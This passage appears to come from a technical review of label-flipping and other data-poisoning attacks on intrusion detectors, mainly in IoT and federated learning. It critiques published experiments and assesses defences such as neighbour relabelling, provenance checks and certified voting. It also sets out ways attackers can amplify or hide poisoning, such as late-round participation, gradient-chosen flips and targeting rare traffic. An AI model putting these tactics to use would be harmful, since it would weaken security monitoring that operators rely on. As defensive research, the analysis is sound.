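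The difference between the Hoeffding tree and Leveraging Bagging is poor evidence that single trees resist label flips better than ensembles. Chance may explain much of it, because Nwokoye and colleagues leave comparisons across repeated runs to future work. In their separate test with random noise added to the features, the adaptive random forest scored 0.981 with 40% of its rows altered, higher than its 0.942 on clean data.

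### A defence that adds flipped copies

Nwokoye and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which exposes a model to attacks while it learns. For each training batch, they made an extra sample with the same kind of attack and trained the model on both. This makes some sense for noisy features, because a slightly distorted scan should still be labeled as a scan, but with flipped labels the method deliberately trains the model on wrong labels.

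The results are easier to understand if the task had two classes and the defence copied every row with its label flipped. This is an interpretation of the published tables, which the researchers don't give themselves. The learner would then receive every flow twice, once with each label, whatever the attacker's flip rate. The flip rate would affect only the order of the two copies, with the false label second on clean data and the correct label second when the attacker had flipped every label.

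A learner that gives more weight to recent examples would then do badly on clean data and well when every label is flipped. SRP followed this pattern with the defence, scoring 0.112 on clean data and 0.906 when every label was flipped. Without the defence, it scored 0.936 on clean data. The other classifiers matched the pattern less closely. The defended Hoeffding tree scored 0.058 at all three rates, as if it faced a tie each time and always broke it the same way, but the defended adaptive tree kept its score of 0.942 on clean data.

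The paper calls defended SRP the most robust configuration against label flipping. An owner who knew that every label was false could do better by reversing the undefended model's answers, which would raise accuracy from 0.055 to 0.945. At the 0.4 flipping rate, the defence improved only Leveraging Bagging, from 0.191 to 0.296, and made the other four classifiers worse.

### Drift signals that did not follow the flips

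EDDM signalled more drifts than DDM or ADWIN, so the researchers analysed its signals in detail. In the label-flipping runs, none of them coincided with a flipped sample. This result is impossible if EDDM was monitoring the poisoned training data, because at a flipping rate of 1.0 every sample was flipped and every signal would have coincided with one.

In 15 of the 30 label-flipping runs, all the scores match those of a model that always gives the same answer. Regardless of flip rate or defence, EDDM signalled 13 drifts in each of the six runs where that answer was the larger class and 10 in each of the nine where it was the smaller class. A model that always answers "attack" is wrong on exactly the benign flows, so EDDM would have been measuring the gaps between benign flows in an unaltered test stream. These counts therefore cannot show whether flipped labels cause false resets.

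### Flipping the examples a model keeps

*Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* tests label flipping on a replay buffer, the store of old examples that some systems keep for retraining. The researchers trained a detector on CICIDS2017, which contains no IoT traffic, in four stages that each introduced two new classes. After each stage, they stored 1%, 5% or 10% of each class's training flows in the buffer and changed every stored label to a random wrong class.

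Flipping every label in the 1% store cut accuracy from 0.9995 to 0.0053. The paper calls this a 1% poison rate, but 1% is the size of the store. The same detector scored 0.0052 without any store, so by this measure the attacker could have done as much harm by deleting the examples.

The poisoned detector had probably learned the two newest classes and got almost everything else wrong. Its accuracy nearly equals those classes' 0.52% share of the test flows, and its macro-F1 of 0.207 is roughly what good results on two of eight classes would give. The attack was more extreme than ordinary random flipping, because no stored example kept its correct label. With eight classes, theory suggests that flipping half the stored labels at random would do much less damage.

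Benign traffic appeared only in the first stage of this test. When the researchers ran it without an attack and included benign traffic in every stage, the detector with no store finished at 0.771 instead of 0.005. A deployed detector would keep receiving benign traffic, so losing or corrupting its store might reduce overall accuracy less than in this test, though it could still forget old attacks.

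### User feedback and connected vehicles

In *A Data-Centric Anomaly-Based Detection System for Interactive Machine Learning Setups*, Bugeja and Persson studied false feedback to a virtual sensor, which is software that combines data from several devices to report something none of them measures directly. Their sensor used data from a camera, a climate sensor, lights and a phone to infer what people were doing in a university room. Users could correct it by submitting labels such as "silent" or "gathering" through an app.

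The researchers used 600 records, some from the real room and some from a simulator, and poisoned 35% of the training data by flipping activity labels. They then trained classifiers to spot the false feedback. A random forest was 97.7% accurate. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/43, and together with the F1 scores they suggest that the test set had 43 records and the random forest misclassified one.

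The task was also easy. The false reports described meetings or gatherings before 08:00 or after 19:00, and came from someone other than the two usual users. The forest's inputs included both the time and the user, and Bugeja and Persson acknowledge that simple programmed rules would have worked too. An attacker with a usual user's password could avoid both signs by submitting false reports during office hours. The experiment did not measure how much the false labels harmed the virtual sensor, and its detector had to be retrained in batches.

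In *LFD-IDS*, Pooranian, Taheri and Martinelli (2025) flipped labels on tyre temperature, tyre pressure and location data from connected vehicles. The attack records were real readings that researchers had altered to look abnormal. The system is meant to work in real time, but its neural network trained for ten passes over a stored dataset, so the results provide little evidence about learning from a stream.

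The paper presents two attacks, but their published steps are the same. Each draws random samples from the training data, flips 30%, 40% or 50% of the labels in each sample, trains a model on each sample and combines the results. Under one attack, test accuracy fell from 99.96% to 67.26% at a 30% flip rate and to 51.09% at 50%. Both reduced figures match the training accuracy in the final pass exactly. A model that predicted every true label correctly would score about 70% and 50% against the flipped training labels, so the reported fall may mostly measure disagreement with false labels.

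Pooranian and colleagues also tried a defence that sorts the records into two clusters and relabels those closer than average to their cluster's centre. It restored accuracy to at least 99.85%, even when 50% of the labels had been flipped. Flipping half the labels at random leaves no information in them about which cluster contains the attacks, so that information must come from elsewhere, perhaps from the small set of accurate labels that the paper says its approach requires.

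### Poisoning without flips in distributed online training

*How to attack distributed machine learning via online training* (Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal, 2020) describes an F-Secure experiment on an anomaly detector that had no labels to flip. The data were one day's records from 247 computers, not IoT devices. Each computer counted how often one program started another, and a server added up the counts. The detector flagged cases where one common program started another that it rarely starts, such as a word processor opening a command window.

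The attacker controlled one computer and wanted a suspicious pair of programs to look normal after the next update. Reporting exactly the number of extra launches that the researchers calculated worked about half the time, and reporting 20% more worked every time. If either program was fairly uncommon, the attack needed only a few hundred or a few thousand false launches, compared with the about 91,000 launches that an average computer reported each day.

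In a less direct attack, Kirichenko and colleagues reported other rare pairs, which shifted the thresholds for what counted as suspicious. Adding 9,047 launches, or 0.04% of the total, moved one target from anomaly category 50 to the less suspicious category 30. They note that ordinary drift could easily cause changes of that size. They also tried reporting negative counts, which worked in 70% to 80% of cases, but a server could simply reject such counts.

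These attacks resemble putting malicious traffic into a baseline recording, and they succeeded within a single update. They also relied on the server adding raw counts, which let a busy computer outweigh a quiet one. One honest computer reported 5.6 million launches, a quarter of the total. The researchers suggest having each computer send frequencies instead, which would limit each to 1/247 of the model. They also compared a poisoned report with the same computer's earlier one, which exposed large injections, but injections of a few hundred launches were still hard to detect.

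## Experiments on models trained across many devices

In federated learning, a malicious client trains on flipped labels and sends the server only the resulting update, not the labels. The damage depends on how much of that update remains after the server averages it with the updates from honest clients.

### How false labels reach the shared model

Logistic regression is simple enough to work through by hand. The model has weights $w$ and gives a flow with features $x$ a probability $p$ of being an attack. Let $y$ be 1 for a flow labelled "attack" and 0 for one labelled "benign". The gradient, the direction in which changing the weights raises the penalty fastest, is then

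$$(p-y)\,x,$$

and training moves the weights the opposite way. If all the weights start at zero, $p$ is one half for every flow. An attack flow contributes $-\tfrac12 x$ to the gradient and a benign flow $+\tfrac12 x$. A client that flips every label swaps those signs, so it sends exactly the reverse of its honest gradient.

Suppose that all clients hold equal amounts of similar data, so that the honest ones send roughly the same gradient $g$, and that a share $f$ of the clients flip every label. The server's average is

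$$(1-f)\,g+f\,(-g)=(1-2f)\,g.$$

With one malicious client in eight, the first step is 75% as long as it should be, and with three in eight it is 25% as long. The step points in the right direction when the fraction of malicious clients, $f$, is below one half.

The exact reversal holds only for that first step. Once the model gives an attack flow a probability of 0.95, an honest client's gradient for it has shrunk to $-0.05x$, while a flipped label produces $+0.95x$. One malicious client in eight is then enough to push the probability down until it settles at 0.875, or $1-f$, where the honest and malicious gradients cancel. The detector still raises an alarm at the usual threshold of 0.5, but it would miss the attack if the operator had set the threshold at 0.9 to avoid false alarms.

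### Where the averaging argument fails

A client that relabels only attacks reverses the gradient contribution of its attack flows, while its benign flows contribute what an honest client's would. In the first average, the evidence from attacks shrinks to $1-2f$ of its normal size and the evidence from benign flows keeps its full weight, so the model leans towards "benign" from the start. If training continues until the model converges, its threshold for detecting attacks rises, as theory predicts for one-directional flips. With a quarter of the clients malicious, the model classifies a flow as benign unless its probability of being an attack exceeds 0.667.

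Longer local training can strengthen the attack. Clients usually take many training steps before sending an update, and a client that has relabelled every attack has no examples left to stop it from continually lowering the "attack" score. For example, six honest gateways might train a linear model until it gives scans a score of +2, where a positive score means "attack", while two malicious gateways train theirs until it gives scans −7. Averaging the weights of linear models also averages their scores, so the shared model gives scans $(6\times2-2\times7)/8$, or −0.25, and classifies them as benign although three quarters of the gateways are honest.

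The other weak assumption is that clients hold similar data. Their data are usually non-IID, meaning the distribution differs from client to client. For example, if ten of 100 equal gateways have a certain thermostat and an attacker controls six of those ten, the attacker has 6% of the clients but 60% of the labels for that thermostat's traffic. For this traffic $f$ is 0.6 and $1-2f$ is −0.2, so the average moves in the wrong direction. The other 90 gateways have no traffic from that thermostat to correct it.

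### The image experiments that set the pattern

Most discussions of label flipping in federated learning start from *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, by Tolpegin and colleagues. Goldblum and colleagues list earlier work, from 2018, on flips by sybils, which are fake clients run by one attacker. Tolpegin and colleagues used two collections of small images, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and no IoT data. They spread the images evenly and at random over 50 clients. In each of 200 rounds, the server drew five clients and averaged their models. Each malicious client relabelled all its images of one class as another, such as every dog as a cat.

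| Malicious clients | Fall in recall for dogs, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 4% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 7.9 |
| 20% | 25.4 |
| 30% | 49.5 |
| 40% | 69.2 |

With 40% malicious clients, the model recognised no dogs, but its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs made up a tenth of the test images, so misclassifying them could not have lowered accuracy much further. In the tests with 10% malicious clients, the changes in recall for all the classes not involved in the attack added up to a third of a percentage point or less.

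The share of flipped labels alone does not explain a recall of zero. With 40% of the clients malicious, 60% of the dogs were still labelled correctly, and an ideal learner would have recognised the unmistakable ones. The recall is an average of ten runs, so it must have been zero in every run. The cause may be long local training on data with no images labelled "dog", as in the example of the two gateways.

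The result also depended on which clients the server drew in the last round. With five malicious clients among 50, a round has a 42% chance of including at least one, and each one included contributes a fifth of the average. When the last round included a malicious client, recall for the targeted class was on average 12 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 24 points lower on Fashion-MNIST than when it did not. Poisoning that stopped before round 75 did no lasting harm in most runs, because later honest rounds repaired the model. A published score from the final round may therefore depend as much on which clients were drawn last as on the attack.

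An attacker who knows this would try to take part often in the later rounds of training. Tolpegin and colleagues tested this by raising malicious clients' chance of filling each late-round place to between 60% and 90%. When at least 10% of clients were malicious, recall on the targeted class could fall by more than 20 percentage points. They had phones in mind. Many phones train only while charging on wifi, so an attacker's phones can be available when honest users' phones are not. Home gateways stay plugged in all day, so a hijacked gateway probably has less of an advantage.

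### Attacks on federated intrusion detection

Two of the experiments on IoT traffic used very few clients. *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (Rey, Sánchez Sánchez and colleagues, 2021) gave each of eight clients the traffic of one device from N-BaIoT and kept the ninth device for testing. *Cross Device Federated Intrusion Detector for Early Stage Botnet Propagation in IoT* (Famera, Shukla and Bhunia, 2023) used four clients and packets from MedBIoT, a dataset of real and emulated devices infected with three kinds of malware. The table lists them with the image experiment and the weather-station simulation by Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues.

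| Study | Clients | Share malicious | What happens to the training data there | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* | 50, five per round | 2% to 50% | Every label of one class changes to another | Recall for dogs reaches 0% at a share of 40% |
| Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues | 100 gateways | 20% have an infected device, none is hijacked | No labels change; attack traffic equal to 35% of the benign traffic is added | The model accepts all the attack traffic |
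| Rey and colleagues | 8 | 12.5%, 25% or 37.5% | Every label flips | Plain averaging does better than rules meant to resist malicious clients |
| Famera and colleagues | 4 | 25% | All malware packets from port 23 become "benign" | Test accuracy is 70%, against 69% without the attack |

The weather-station attack succeeded with about 6.5% of the training data, and the averaging argument may explain why so little was enough. In a two-class detector, updates from honest clients keep training the model to treat scans as attacks, which counteracts false labels. Here the honest gateways train only on normal traffic, so their updates don't directly counteract the effect of the infected devices. The attack could also be gradual. In a test with 25 affected gateways, added traffic equal to 20% of the benign traffic was enough after three rounds. The model still accepted all normal traffic, so its users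 would have noticed no extra alarms.

Rey and colleagues' experiments come closest to the conditions of the derivation. Their malicious clients flipped every label, all clients had the same number of rows and the same mix of classes, and the server averaged the models after every small batch of training. But each client had a different device, so the data differed between clients. They ran each setting 45 times, leaving each device out of training in turn, and split the data by time to keep near-copies of training rows out of the test set. They reported F1 because 95% of the rows were benign. A model that always predicts "attack" has an F1 of about 10% on this data.

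They also tested an attack that skips the labels. A malicious client computes its honest gradient and multiplies it by a negative number, chosen so that the average of all the clients becomes $-g$. The first-step arithmetic shows how much stronger this is than flipping:

| Malicious clients among eight | Average after flipping every label | Multiplier that makes the average $-g$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.75\,g$ | −15 |
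| 2 | $0.50\,g$ | −7 |
| 3 | $0.25\,g$ | −4.33 |

Flipping every label amounts to a multiplier of −1 at that first step. With a multiplier of −15, a single client consistently made the shared model give the same answer for every flow. Rey and colleagues conclude that averaging is highly vulnerable "even with a single adversary". Their results support this for clients that write their own updates. But against flipped labels, plain averaging was the best of the methods they tried, though scores varied widely depending on which device's client was malicious.

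The attack by Famera and colleagues was narrower. They found that port 23, which the old remote-login service Telnet uses, was the most common source port among the malicious packets, and relabelled those packets as benign on one client. Average accuracy rose by one percentage point. This is weak evidence that the attack is harmless, because runs scored between 54% and 81% without it and between 53% and 89% with it. Ten runs of each kind cannot rule out a loss of seven percentage points. Accuracy over all packets also doesn't measure the attack's success rate, which is the share of malicious port-23 packets that the model classified as benign.

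Elmahfoud, El Hajla and colleagues (2025), in *Label flipping attacks in hierarchical federated learning for intrusion detection in IoT*, found a clearer loss of accuracy in a hierarchical system, where groups of clients send their updates to intermediate servers that combine them and pass the result upwards. Accuracy fell by 10.53%, from about 95% to roughly 85%, with what they call a minimal number of compromised participants. The classes under attack suffered most. If they account for nearly all of the loss, they must have made up at least a tenth of the test data.

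Whether the extra layer protects or exposes the model depends on how the servers weight their averages. If every server weights by the amount of data, the average of the group averages equals the plain average over all clients. But if the top server gives ten groups equal weight and one group has only two clients, each of those two controls 5% of the model, even when there are hundreds of clients.

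### Choosing the flips by gradient

A malicious client receives the current model, so it can use gradients to choose which labels to flip. *Adapt-LFA* (2025) chooses flips that maximise classification errors while keeping the risk of detection low. On CSE-CICIDS2018 (general network traffic) and CICIoV2024 (data from connected vehicles), it cut accuracy by 10% for a recurrent neural network and 13% for a convolutional one, more than ordinary label flipping did.

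In the earlier logistic example, if the model already classifies a flow as an attack with a probability of 0.95, one false label offsets 19 correct labels on identical flows. At a probability of 0.55, it offsets only slightly more than one. Late in training, an attacker with a limited number of flips could therefore gain by using them on the flows that the model classifies correctly with the most confidence.

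Those flips are also the easiest to find in central training, but a federated server has no labels to compare. It can check only the size and direction of the update, which mixes the effects of true and false labels. An attacker who knows the model can tune the flips to keep the update within the normal range. However, the fall of 10% to 13% is in the detector's overall performance, so the attack is better suited to making operators lose trust in the system than to getting one particular scan through.

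### Losses without an attacker

Federated training can ruin a detector even without an attack. Robalino-Díaz, Cabrera-Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Structural impact of non-IID heterogeneity on federated behavioral anomaly detection*, combined Edge-IIoTset, ToN_IoT and records from medical devices, and split them among ten clients. Without any poisoning, they trained logistic regression once on all the data together and once by federated averaging, with every client taking part in all 20 rounds.

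| | Central training | Federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.993 | 0.530 |
| Precision | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| AUC | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Missed anomalies, of 15,420 | 101 | 7,246 |
| False alarms | 484 | 14 |
| Recall, medical devices only | 0.995 | 0.290 |

Flipping labels only from attack to benign would produce the same pattern of many more misses, hardly any false alarms and an unchanged AUC. Someone who compared a poisoned federated model with a clean central one could therefore wrongly blame an attacker for the 46-point loss.

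The round at which training stops also affects the measured recall. Recall stayed at 0.99 for the first four rounds and then began to fluctuate. It was 0.836 in round 18, 0.373 in round 19 and 0.530 in round 20. A poisoned run and a clean run that ended one round apart could differ by more than the effect reported for most attacks in this literature.

Robalino-Díaz and colleagues attribute the loss to probabilities that no longer match the fixed threshold of 0.5. Rescaling the probabilities afterwards raised overall recall to 0.999. Recall for the medical devices rose to 0.990, but their balanced accuracy of 0.607 implies false alarms on about 78% of normal records, compared with almost none before rescaling. Since 95% of the medical records were anomalies, a model could score well on them by raising an alarm nearly every time.

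It is unclear why the loss took this form. Clients whose records are almost all anomalies would be expected to make the shared model more likely to raise alarms, but it became less likely to do so. The paper's record counts don't help explain this because they are inconsistent, with one client listed as having 113 records in total but 3,049 in its test set. The inputs also include the proportion of anomalous events in each record, which summarizes the labels, so the scores in both columns are probably too high. The gap between the two models remains because they had the same inputs and test data, but its size may be specific to this experiment.

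Another comparison without an attacker suggests that how much uneven data hurts a detector depends on the method. In *Fed-DTCN* (2026), a supervised detector got noticeably worse when the classes were spread very unevenly over the clients, while a design that learns common benign patterns separately from each client's peculiarities kept its F1 near 96%. So the control for a poisoning experiment has to be a clean federated run of the same method, with the same division of data and number of rounds. Repeating both runs would show how much of the difference between them is noise.

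### How many clients could be malicious

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, object to the whole premise that an attacker might hold a fifth or more of the clients. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which trains its phone keyboard this way. The keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of the clients would need 250 million phones. They set out what they consider practical against what earlier papers on general, untargeted damage had assumed:

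| | Practical | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Clients with poisoned data | Up to 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Clients that write harmful updates | Up to 0.01% | 20% to 50% |
| Total clients, if they are devices | 1,000 to 10 billion | 50 to 100 |
| Total clients, if they are organisations | 2 to 100 | 50 to 100 |

Their reasoning is partly financial. An attacker could buy phones at about $25 each and break into them, rent a botnet, or build one. The attacker would then have to avoid detection and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Someone with that much access could steal passwords or commit advertising fraud instead. Poisoning data requires less access than rewriting an update, so they assume an attacker could control ten times as many clients that poison data.

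They then tested label flipping at these shares of malicious clients with plain averaging. With 0.1% of clients malicious, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. On handwritten characters, it fell by two points according to one passage of the paper and by about five according to another. Each malicious client had 20,000 to 50,000 poisoned examples, while an honest client in the image tests had 20 to 50. On both image datasets, the damage was negligible with up to 1% of clients malicious if each malicious client had no more than 1,000 times the average amount of data.

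Random client selection provides much of the protection. If the server draws 50 clients per round and 0.1% of clients are malicious, about 95% of rounds include no malicious clients. The averaging formula also implies that the attack has little effect, since the honest gradient keeps 99.8% of its length at $f=0.001$.

### Whether the objection carries over to connected devices

The objection seems right for a manufacturer that trains one detector across a million homes. An attacker would need to control 200,000 gateways to reach the 20% used in the weather-station simulation, so results at 30% or 40% are of little use for judging the risk to such a system.

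Many proposed IoT federations are much smaller. A share of 0.1% cannot occur among fewer than 1,000 clients, because one client is already more than that. Suppose that 1% of gateways everywhere are compromised, each independently of the others:

| Clients in the federation | Share held by one malicious client | Chance of at least one | Chance that at least 20% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
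| 10 | 10% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | Practically none |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | Practically none |

A small federation usually has no compromised clients, but even one gives the attacker a share as large as those that Shejwalkar and colleagues call impractical. Small federations also tend to use all their clients in every round, so random selection does not protect them.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that members of small groups would be hard to break into and stay inside, because they expect them to be organisations such as banks and hospitals, with contracts between them and professionals maintaining the software. In their tests, an outsider who could only feed false data to the members' own users or customers achieved nothing. This argument holds for some IoT federations, such as that of Rey and colleagues, who place their clients in mobile base stations and describe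 them as few, powerful and reliable. It is less convincing for five workshops that each have an old gateway in a cupboard. Famera and colleagues had ordinary devices in mind but simulated only four, so their 25% was the lowest share they could have tested.

The assumption that break-ins are independent also fails. Attackers take over devices product by product, as with the set-top boxes that left the factory with a backdoor, so if a federation trains a separate model for each product, one flaw can give an attacker access to most of its clients' data. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a working system keeps out fake accounts and similar tricks, and argue that a provider who cannot keep them out should fix that before deploying federated learning. This is sound advice, but checking that a gateway is genuine would not reveal that the camera behind it has been hijacked.

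That distinction also limits the botnet argument. If the gateways do the training, a botnet of cameras controls no federated clients, so its operator cannot flip their labels. The operator can still send attack traffic past the gateways, which is enough to poison a detector that treats the traffic it records as benign, and which takes none of the engineering needed to rewrite updates. A limit on the amount of data per client, which Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend as an easy protection, would not help much either. They consider it plausible for an attacker to have up to 100 times the average amount, but the infected weather stations added only about a third to the data their gateways already had.

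Finally, the results reported with the 0.1% figure are for general accuracy, and an attacker who wants only one kind of traffic to pass needs far less. For example, if 15 of 10,000 gateways serve a rare model of medical pump and ten of those 15 are malicious, the malicious gateways make up 0.1% of the clients, within the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues call practical, but hold two thirds of the labels for that pump. Choosing those ten homes from outside would be difficult, but an attacker who got in through a flaw in the pump's software would start in those homes.

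## Tests of defences

An owner who keeps all the training labels in one place can compare each label with those of similar rows. A federated server receives only updates, so it has to assess the clients from those updates instead. Both checks can wrongly flag unusual labels or clients as malicious.

### Relabelling by nearest neighbours

Paudice and colleagues designed their defence to run before training. It has two settings, a number of neighbours $k$ and a threshold $\eta$ between 0.5 and 1:

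1. Take one training row and find the $k$ other rows with the most similar features.
2. Find the most common label among those neighbours, and the share of them that have it.
3. If the share is at least $\eta$, give the row that label. Otherwise leave it alone.
4. Do the same for every other row, and repeat the whole pass if labels are still changing.

Suppose a port scan is labelled "benign" and eight of its ten nearest neighbours are labelled "attack". The share of neighbours labelled "attack" is 0.8, so a program with $\eta$ set to 0.5 changes the scan's label to "attack", while one with $\eta$ set to 0.9 leaves it as "benign".

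With 20% of the labels flipped, the defence brought the error back to about its level without an attack on the tumour and spam data, and very close to that level on the digits. When no labels were flipped, it made the classifier slightly worse, probably because it also changed some correct labels. Larger values of $k$ worked better when many labels were flipped, and smaller values worked slightly better when few or none were. Raising $\eta$ weakened the defence.

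Paudice and colleagues chose $k$ using a validation set that the attacker could not alter. They expect such a set to be small in practice, but in these tests it had 100 examples, as many as the training set. An owner with that much trustworthy data could have trained on it directly, and the paper does not report how well that would have worked.

*Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* tests a defence that relies more heavily on trusted data. The owner first collects some examples under supervision, for instance by filming the volunteers. Each later example gets the most common label among its nearest trusted neighbours. With nine neighbours and 30% of the untrusted labels flipped, the defence raised the random forest's accuracy from 27% to 88%, compared with 92% on clean data. The 27% comes from the unexplained collapse in that study, so the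 final 88% is more informative than the size of the gain, which means little.

However, it is unclear which examples the program relabelled. The published procedure never uses the submitted labels, so running it on all the untrusted data would have produced the same repaired file at every flip rate. Yet the neural network's accuracy fell from 94% at a 1% flip rate to 89% at 30%, and the other three models' accuracy also fell. Relabelling only the flipped examples would produce that pattern, but a real defender would not know which examples had been flipped. The study also does not compare its results with those of a model trained on the trusted examples alone. The nearest-neighbour program predicted over 90% of labels correctly within the trusted data, even when the trusted set was small, so the untrusted data may have added little.

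Abrishami and colleagues tested relabelling on their 20,000 flows from Bot-IoT and reached the opposite conclusion. After flipping a random 30% of the labels, they looked at each flow's ten nearest neighbours and counted the labels that the defence would get wrong. They had no trusted set, so the neighbours' labels came from the poisoned data.

| Error after relabelling | Average over five rounds |
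|---|---|
| Correctly labelled attack changed to "benign" | 384 |
| Attack flipped to "benign" and not restored | 123 |
| Benign flow flipped to "attack" and not restored | 9 |
| Correctly labelled benign flow changed to "attack" | 30 |
| Total | 546 |

Abrishami and colleagues conclude that the method is not a powerful defence against random flips, but their counts suggest that it removed about nine tenths of the errors. If each round used all 20,000 flows, the attack made about 6,000 labels wrong and the defence reduced that to 546, or 2.7% of the data. They also state that all their experiments used five-fold cross-validation, so a round may have covered only 16,000 flows. In that case, the number of wrong labels fell from 4,800 to 546, or 3.4% of the data.

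The count of 546 may be too low, possibly because the published table leaves out some cases. Even if all ten neighbours share the flow's true class, random flips at 30% give six or more of them the wrong label 4.7% of the time. That alone would leave about 950 wrong labels among 20,000 flows, or 760 among 16,000, and ties would add more.

The pessimistic verdict is fairer for the benign class, which has only 477 flows in the sample. Assuming 20,000 flows in total, about 438 of these were labelled "benign" after the defence, along with 507 attacks. More than half of the flows labelled "benign" were still attacks, down from about 95% before relabelling. A detector trained on the repaired file might still miss attacks, but the experiment only counted labels and did not train a detector.

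Random flips are also the attack this defence handles best. An attacker who knew about the defence would flip a whole cluster instead, and none of these trials tested that. Comparing the cluster with its trusted neighbours would reveal the flips if the trusted set contained the same kind of traffic. For a new kind of scan, the nearest trusted rows might well be benign, so the flips could go undetected.

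### Checking the data by source

A cluster of false labels that agree with each other may still be detectable by its origin. Baracaldo and colleagues therefore use provenance, a record of where each row came from, such as the device, its firmware version or the user's account. Their program groups the untrusted rows by one of these, for example by device. It trains one model on all the rows and another without one device's rows, then tests both on trusted data. If the second model does better, the program discards that device's rows.

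Leaving out honest data also changes the score a little, so the program first measures that change by training models with and without batches of trusted data. In the tests, Baracaldo and colleagues discarded a device only if leaving it out changed the score by more than the average change in 20 such trials plus one standard deviation. When there are so many devices that one hardly affects the model, they suggest judging it against random selections of 10 to 20 others and averaging the results.

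An earlier paper by Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, compared the method with Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which tests rows one at a time. The comparison used artificial points with two features. The attacker flipped a point's label and also moved its features towards the other class. With 50 rows from each device, the accuracies were as follows.

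| Devices compromised | No defence | RONI | Provenance | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 89.0% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 65.9% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 50.6% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

With 10% of devices compromised, the model was 2.4 points less accurate with the defence than without it. The defence had probably discarded honest devices, each of which removed 50 good rows. The 10% case is the most realistic in the table, since few attackers could take over a third of the sources. With only 10 rows per device, and again 10% of devices compromised, the defence raised accuracy from 68.4% to 80.2%. The later paper added the calibration trials, which should make the defence discard fewer honest devices, and found that it helped even with 70% of devices compromised. That test used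 300 trusted rows for 1,000 training rows.

The method can also run without any trusted data. The program then splits each device's rows into a training part and a test part, and removes a device's rows from both parts while judging that device. Removing them from the test part is essential because a correct prediction on a poisoned row counts as an error. In a small simulation in the earlier paper, removing the poisoned rows only from the training part moved the model's boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the correct value of zero, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%. Removing them from the test part too raised accuracy to 93%, and the program identified the source as malicious. On handwritten digits, the version without trusted data helped only while less than a quarter of the data was poisoned.

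One device's false points can still hide another's. In the simulation with false points at 5 and 2.5, suppose a different device supplied each group. When the program leaves out the device with points at 5, the boundary moves back towards zero and the other device's points become errors. Accuracy drops from 89% to 78%, so the first device appears honest. The program still catches the second device, and Baracaldo and colleagues suggest rechecking all the others whenever it catches one. For 1,000 devices, that could raise the number of comparisons from 1,000 to about a million, though checking the most likely culprits first would reduce that number.

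The method depends on source records that an attacker cannot forge. Baracaldo and colleagues propose sensors that sign their data with a physical unclonable function, which derives a key from tiny manufacturing differences in a chip, and a store whose contents nobody can edit. Neither helps against an insider who flips 1% of every device's labels after collection, since no device then looks worse than the others. The trusted data must also contain the traffic that the attacker wants to hide. If a rare scan makes up 0.1% of the test rows, missing all of it lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, which would be hard to tell from chance. The experiments changed features as well as labels and used no IoT data, so they support the general idea more than any particular estimate of how well it works against label flipping.

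### A guarantee for a limited number of flips

A defence that stops one attack may fail against another. Certified defences instead come with a proof that no choice of up to $r$ label flips can change a given prediction. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* covers designs including partition aggregation, which is simple enough to derive here.

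The owner splits the training rows into groups by a fixed rule that looks only at the features, so that flipping a label cannot move a row to another group. A separate model learns from each group, with no randomness that the labels could affect, and the models vote on every new flow. One flip changes one group's data and so at most one vote. At worst that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the winner has $a$ votes and the runner-up has $b$, then $r$ flips cannot change the result as long as

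$$a-b>2r.$$

Suppose 100,000 flows are split into 1,000 groups of 100, with one model trained on each group. If 820 models answer "attack" and 180 answer "benign", the lead is 640 votes, and no set of 319 label flips can change the answer. A unanimous vote is safe against any 499 flips, about 0.5% of all labels. Knowing the design does not help an attacker, because the proof already allows for the worst choice of flips.

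The proof covers only whether the flips can change the ensemble's answer, which may already be wrong. If one type of attack has 150 of the 100,000 examples, these fall into at most 150 of the 1,000 groups, so at least 850 models are trained without any. If those models classify the attack as benign traffic, the ensemble misses it and certifies the wrong answer. With only ten groups, each would have about 15 examples of the attack, but even a unanimous vote would be safe against only four flips. The guarantee is weakest for small classes, which are also the ones an attacker can hide with the fewest flips.

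Voting can protect a federated detector in a similar way, with clients in place of groups. *BRFID* tests this on CICIDS2017, which contains no IoT traffic. Each of three clients trained 100 decision trees, and one client flipped 20%, 40% or 60% of its labels. The 200 trees from the honest clients outvoted the other 100, and the pooled detector's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96%. The test was a single run, and the result depends on the two honest clients agreeing. Each type of attack was concentrated at one client, but 40% of its examples went to other clients. If an attack type had appeared only at the malicious client, the honest clients' trees could not have corrected its labels.

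The same study proposes that a server with some correctly labelled traffic could catch the attacker by testing each client's trees separately. The malicious client's accuracy fell from 99.96% to 97.65% at a 40% flip rate and to 84.33% at 60%, while the honest clients' accuracy did not change. Nobody has yet built a detector that uses this signal and measured its false alarms. The 84.33% is surprisingly high, because the paper's formula flips labels in both directions, and a model trained on data with 60% of both classes reversed should be wrong most of the time. A score a little above 80% would be natural if the attacker relabelled only attacks and these made up about a fifth of the traffic, as in CICIDS2017 overall. An attacker who relabelled one rare type of scan would lower accuracy much less and be harder to detect.

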